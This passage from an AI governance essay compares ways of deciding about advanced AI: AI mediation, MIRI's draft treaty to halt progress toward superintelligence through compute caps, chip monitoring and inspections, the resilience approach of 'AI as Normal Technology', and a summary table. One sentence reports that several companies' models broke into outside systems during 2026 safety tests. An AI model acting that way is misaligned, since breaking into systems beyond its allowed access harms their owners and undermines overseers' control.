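An AI mediator that searches for wording everyone can accept may settle on wording that commits nobody to anything. Amodei and Zuckerberg reached that kind of agreement without an AI mediator when they both signed the White House accord. The result also depends on the rule for choosing among drafts. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) hoped to use such tools to steer both governments and advanced AI by "the will of humanity", but they took no position on the right way to combine people's wishes. If the subject were AI itself, people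 would also have good reason to object to a mediator built by an AI company.

### A treaty to stop short of superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal needs the most agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

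The draft treaty bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval above 10²². The ceiling is a tenth of the level at which European law presumes that a model is among the most powerful. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system.

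Training advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and verification relies on this. Countries would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each of the larger permitted training runs, and that member states could request short-notice inspections elsewhere. The two countries would also keep using their own spies.

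Counting chips is not enough, because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be trained within the treaty's ceiling in just over four years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team later suggested that the factor might be as high as 60 for developers who are catching up, which would cut the time to little more than a year. The treaty therefore also bans research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

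A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would make decisions unanimously. Either country could stop the other from relaxing the rules, even if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to help ensure that it no longer had the means to build superintelligence. Members could punish violators with sanctions and, as a last resort, with limited cyberattacks or military strikes. The drafters want to prevent a war by giving frightened countries other ways to respond, but a strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centre could start one.

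The treaty cannot work without both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues think if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to sign in 2025, and Trump has since said he sees no reason to cooperate while the United States is ahead.

MIRI suggests reaching the treaty in stages, starting with joint promises about how not to use AI, followed by secure channels between officials. Weak versions of both now exist, but neither step limits how powerful AI can become. Trump and Xi set up the incident channel and agreed in November 2026 that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

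Some preparation for a treaty needs no agreement among elites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that good verification methods can help bring about a treaty. Researchers can develop these methods now, and governments that doubt whether a rival's promises can be checked would then have one less reason to refuse.

### Does anyone need to make a single decision?

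Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it is a mistake to look for one big decision. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades and stayed under human control. New AI methods may arrive quickly, but turning them into products and adapting organisations to them takes time. Electricity did little to make factories more productive for nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, because owners had to redesign the factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

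If change is slow, societies have time to correct their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Hospitals and power grid operators could use AI to find their own security flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. These measures help whether or not an attack involves AI, so people who disagree about AI can support them for different reasons.

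Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, that trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands would be more fragile. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the core methods of AI are widely known, and freely available models are only months behind the best. A government that relied on restrictions would have to keep extending them. They also point out that the United States once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

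Resilience doesn't require rivals to reach a bargain, but it requires many agencies and legislators to spend money and work together. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the American government is bad at this. They warned that policymakers would be forced into drastic measures that were more burdensome and less effective if they did not improve. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic a few weeks later closely fits this description.

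Also in 2026, several companies' models broke into outside systems during safety tests, when hardly anyone had adopted them. These events are harder to reconcile with their view that the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, not its development, because slow adoption by hospitals and law firms doesn't protect against dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

The economic evidence is mixed. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the journalist Derek Thompson that American growth had so far been average. Axios reported in November that growth reached an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because companies were investing heavily in AI. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is what slow adoption would produce. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, replies that AI's effects may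 arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper to carry out than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may strike before defences are ready. Resilience is worth paying for even if this objection is right, because it would reduce the harm from ordinary accidents and attacks. But it depends on society surviving to recover, so people who fear permanently losing control of AI will want other measures as well.

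The proposals that need the least agreement are generally weakest against a sudden and irreversible catastrophe. The table lists them roughly in order, starting with those that need the least:

| Proposal | Who must agree first | How it combines judgments | What enforces it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediation | The people taking part | They rank and criticise drafts | Nothing | A binding decision |
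| Resilience | No single group, though each measure needs money | Each organisation uses its own judgment | Ordinary laws and budgets | Control over what anyone builds |
| Liability and insurance | One legislature, or its courts | Juries and insurers put a price on risk | Lawsuits | Protection against disasters nobody could pay for |
| Science court | Both camps, on the question and the judges | Neutral scientists weigh the evidence | Nothing | A decision about what to do |
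| Futarchy | A legislature willing to obey a market | Traders set prices | The government's promise to follow them | Any warning of extinction |
| Conditional commitments | Enough rivals to trigger them | Each rival decides whether to sign | Fear of restarting the race, or inspections | Any restraint until enough have signed |
| Draft treaty | The United States and China, then nearly every country | A council decides unanimously | Inspections, sanctions and, finally, force | The benefits of more powerful AI, possibly for decades |
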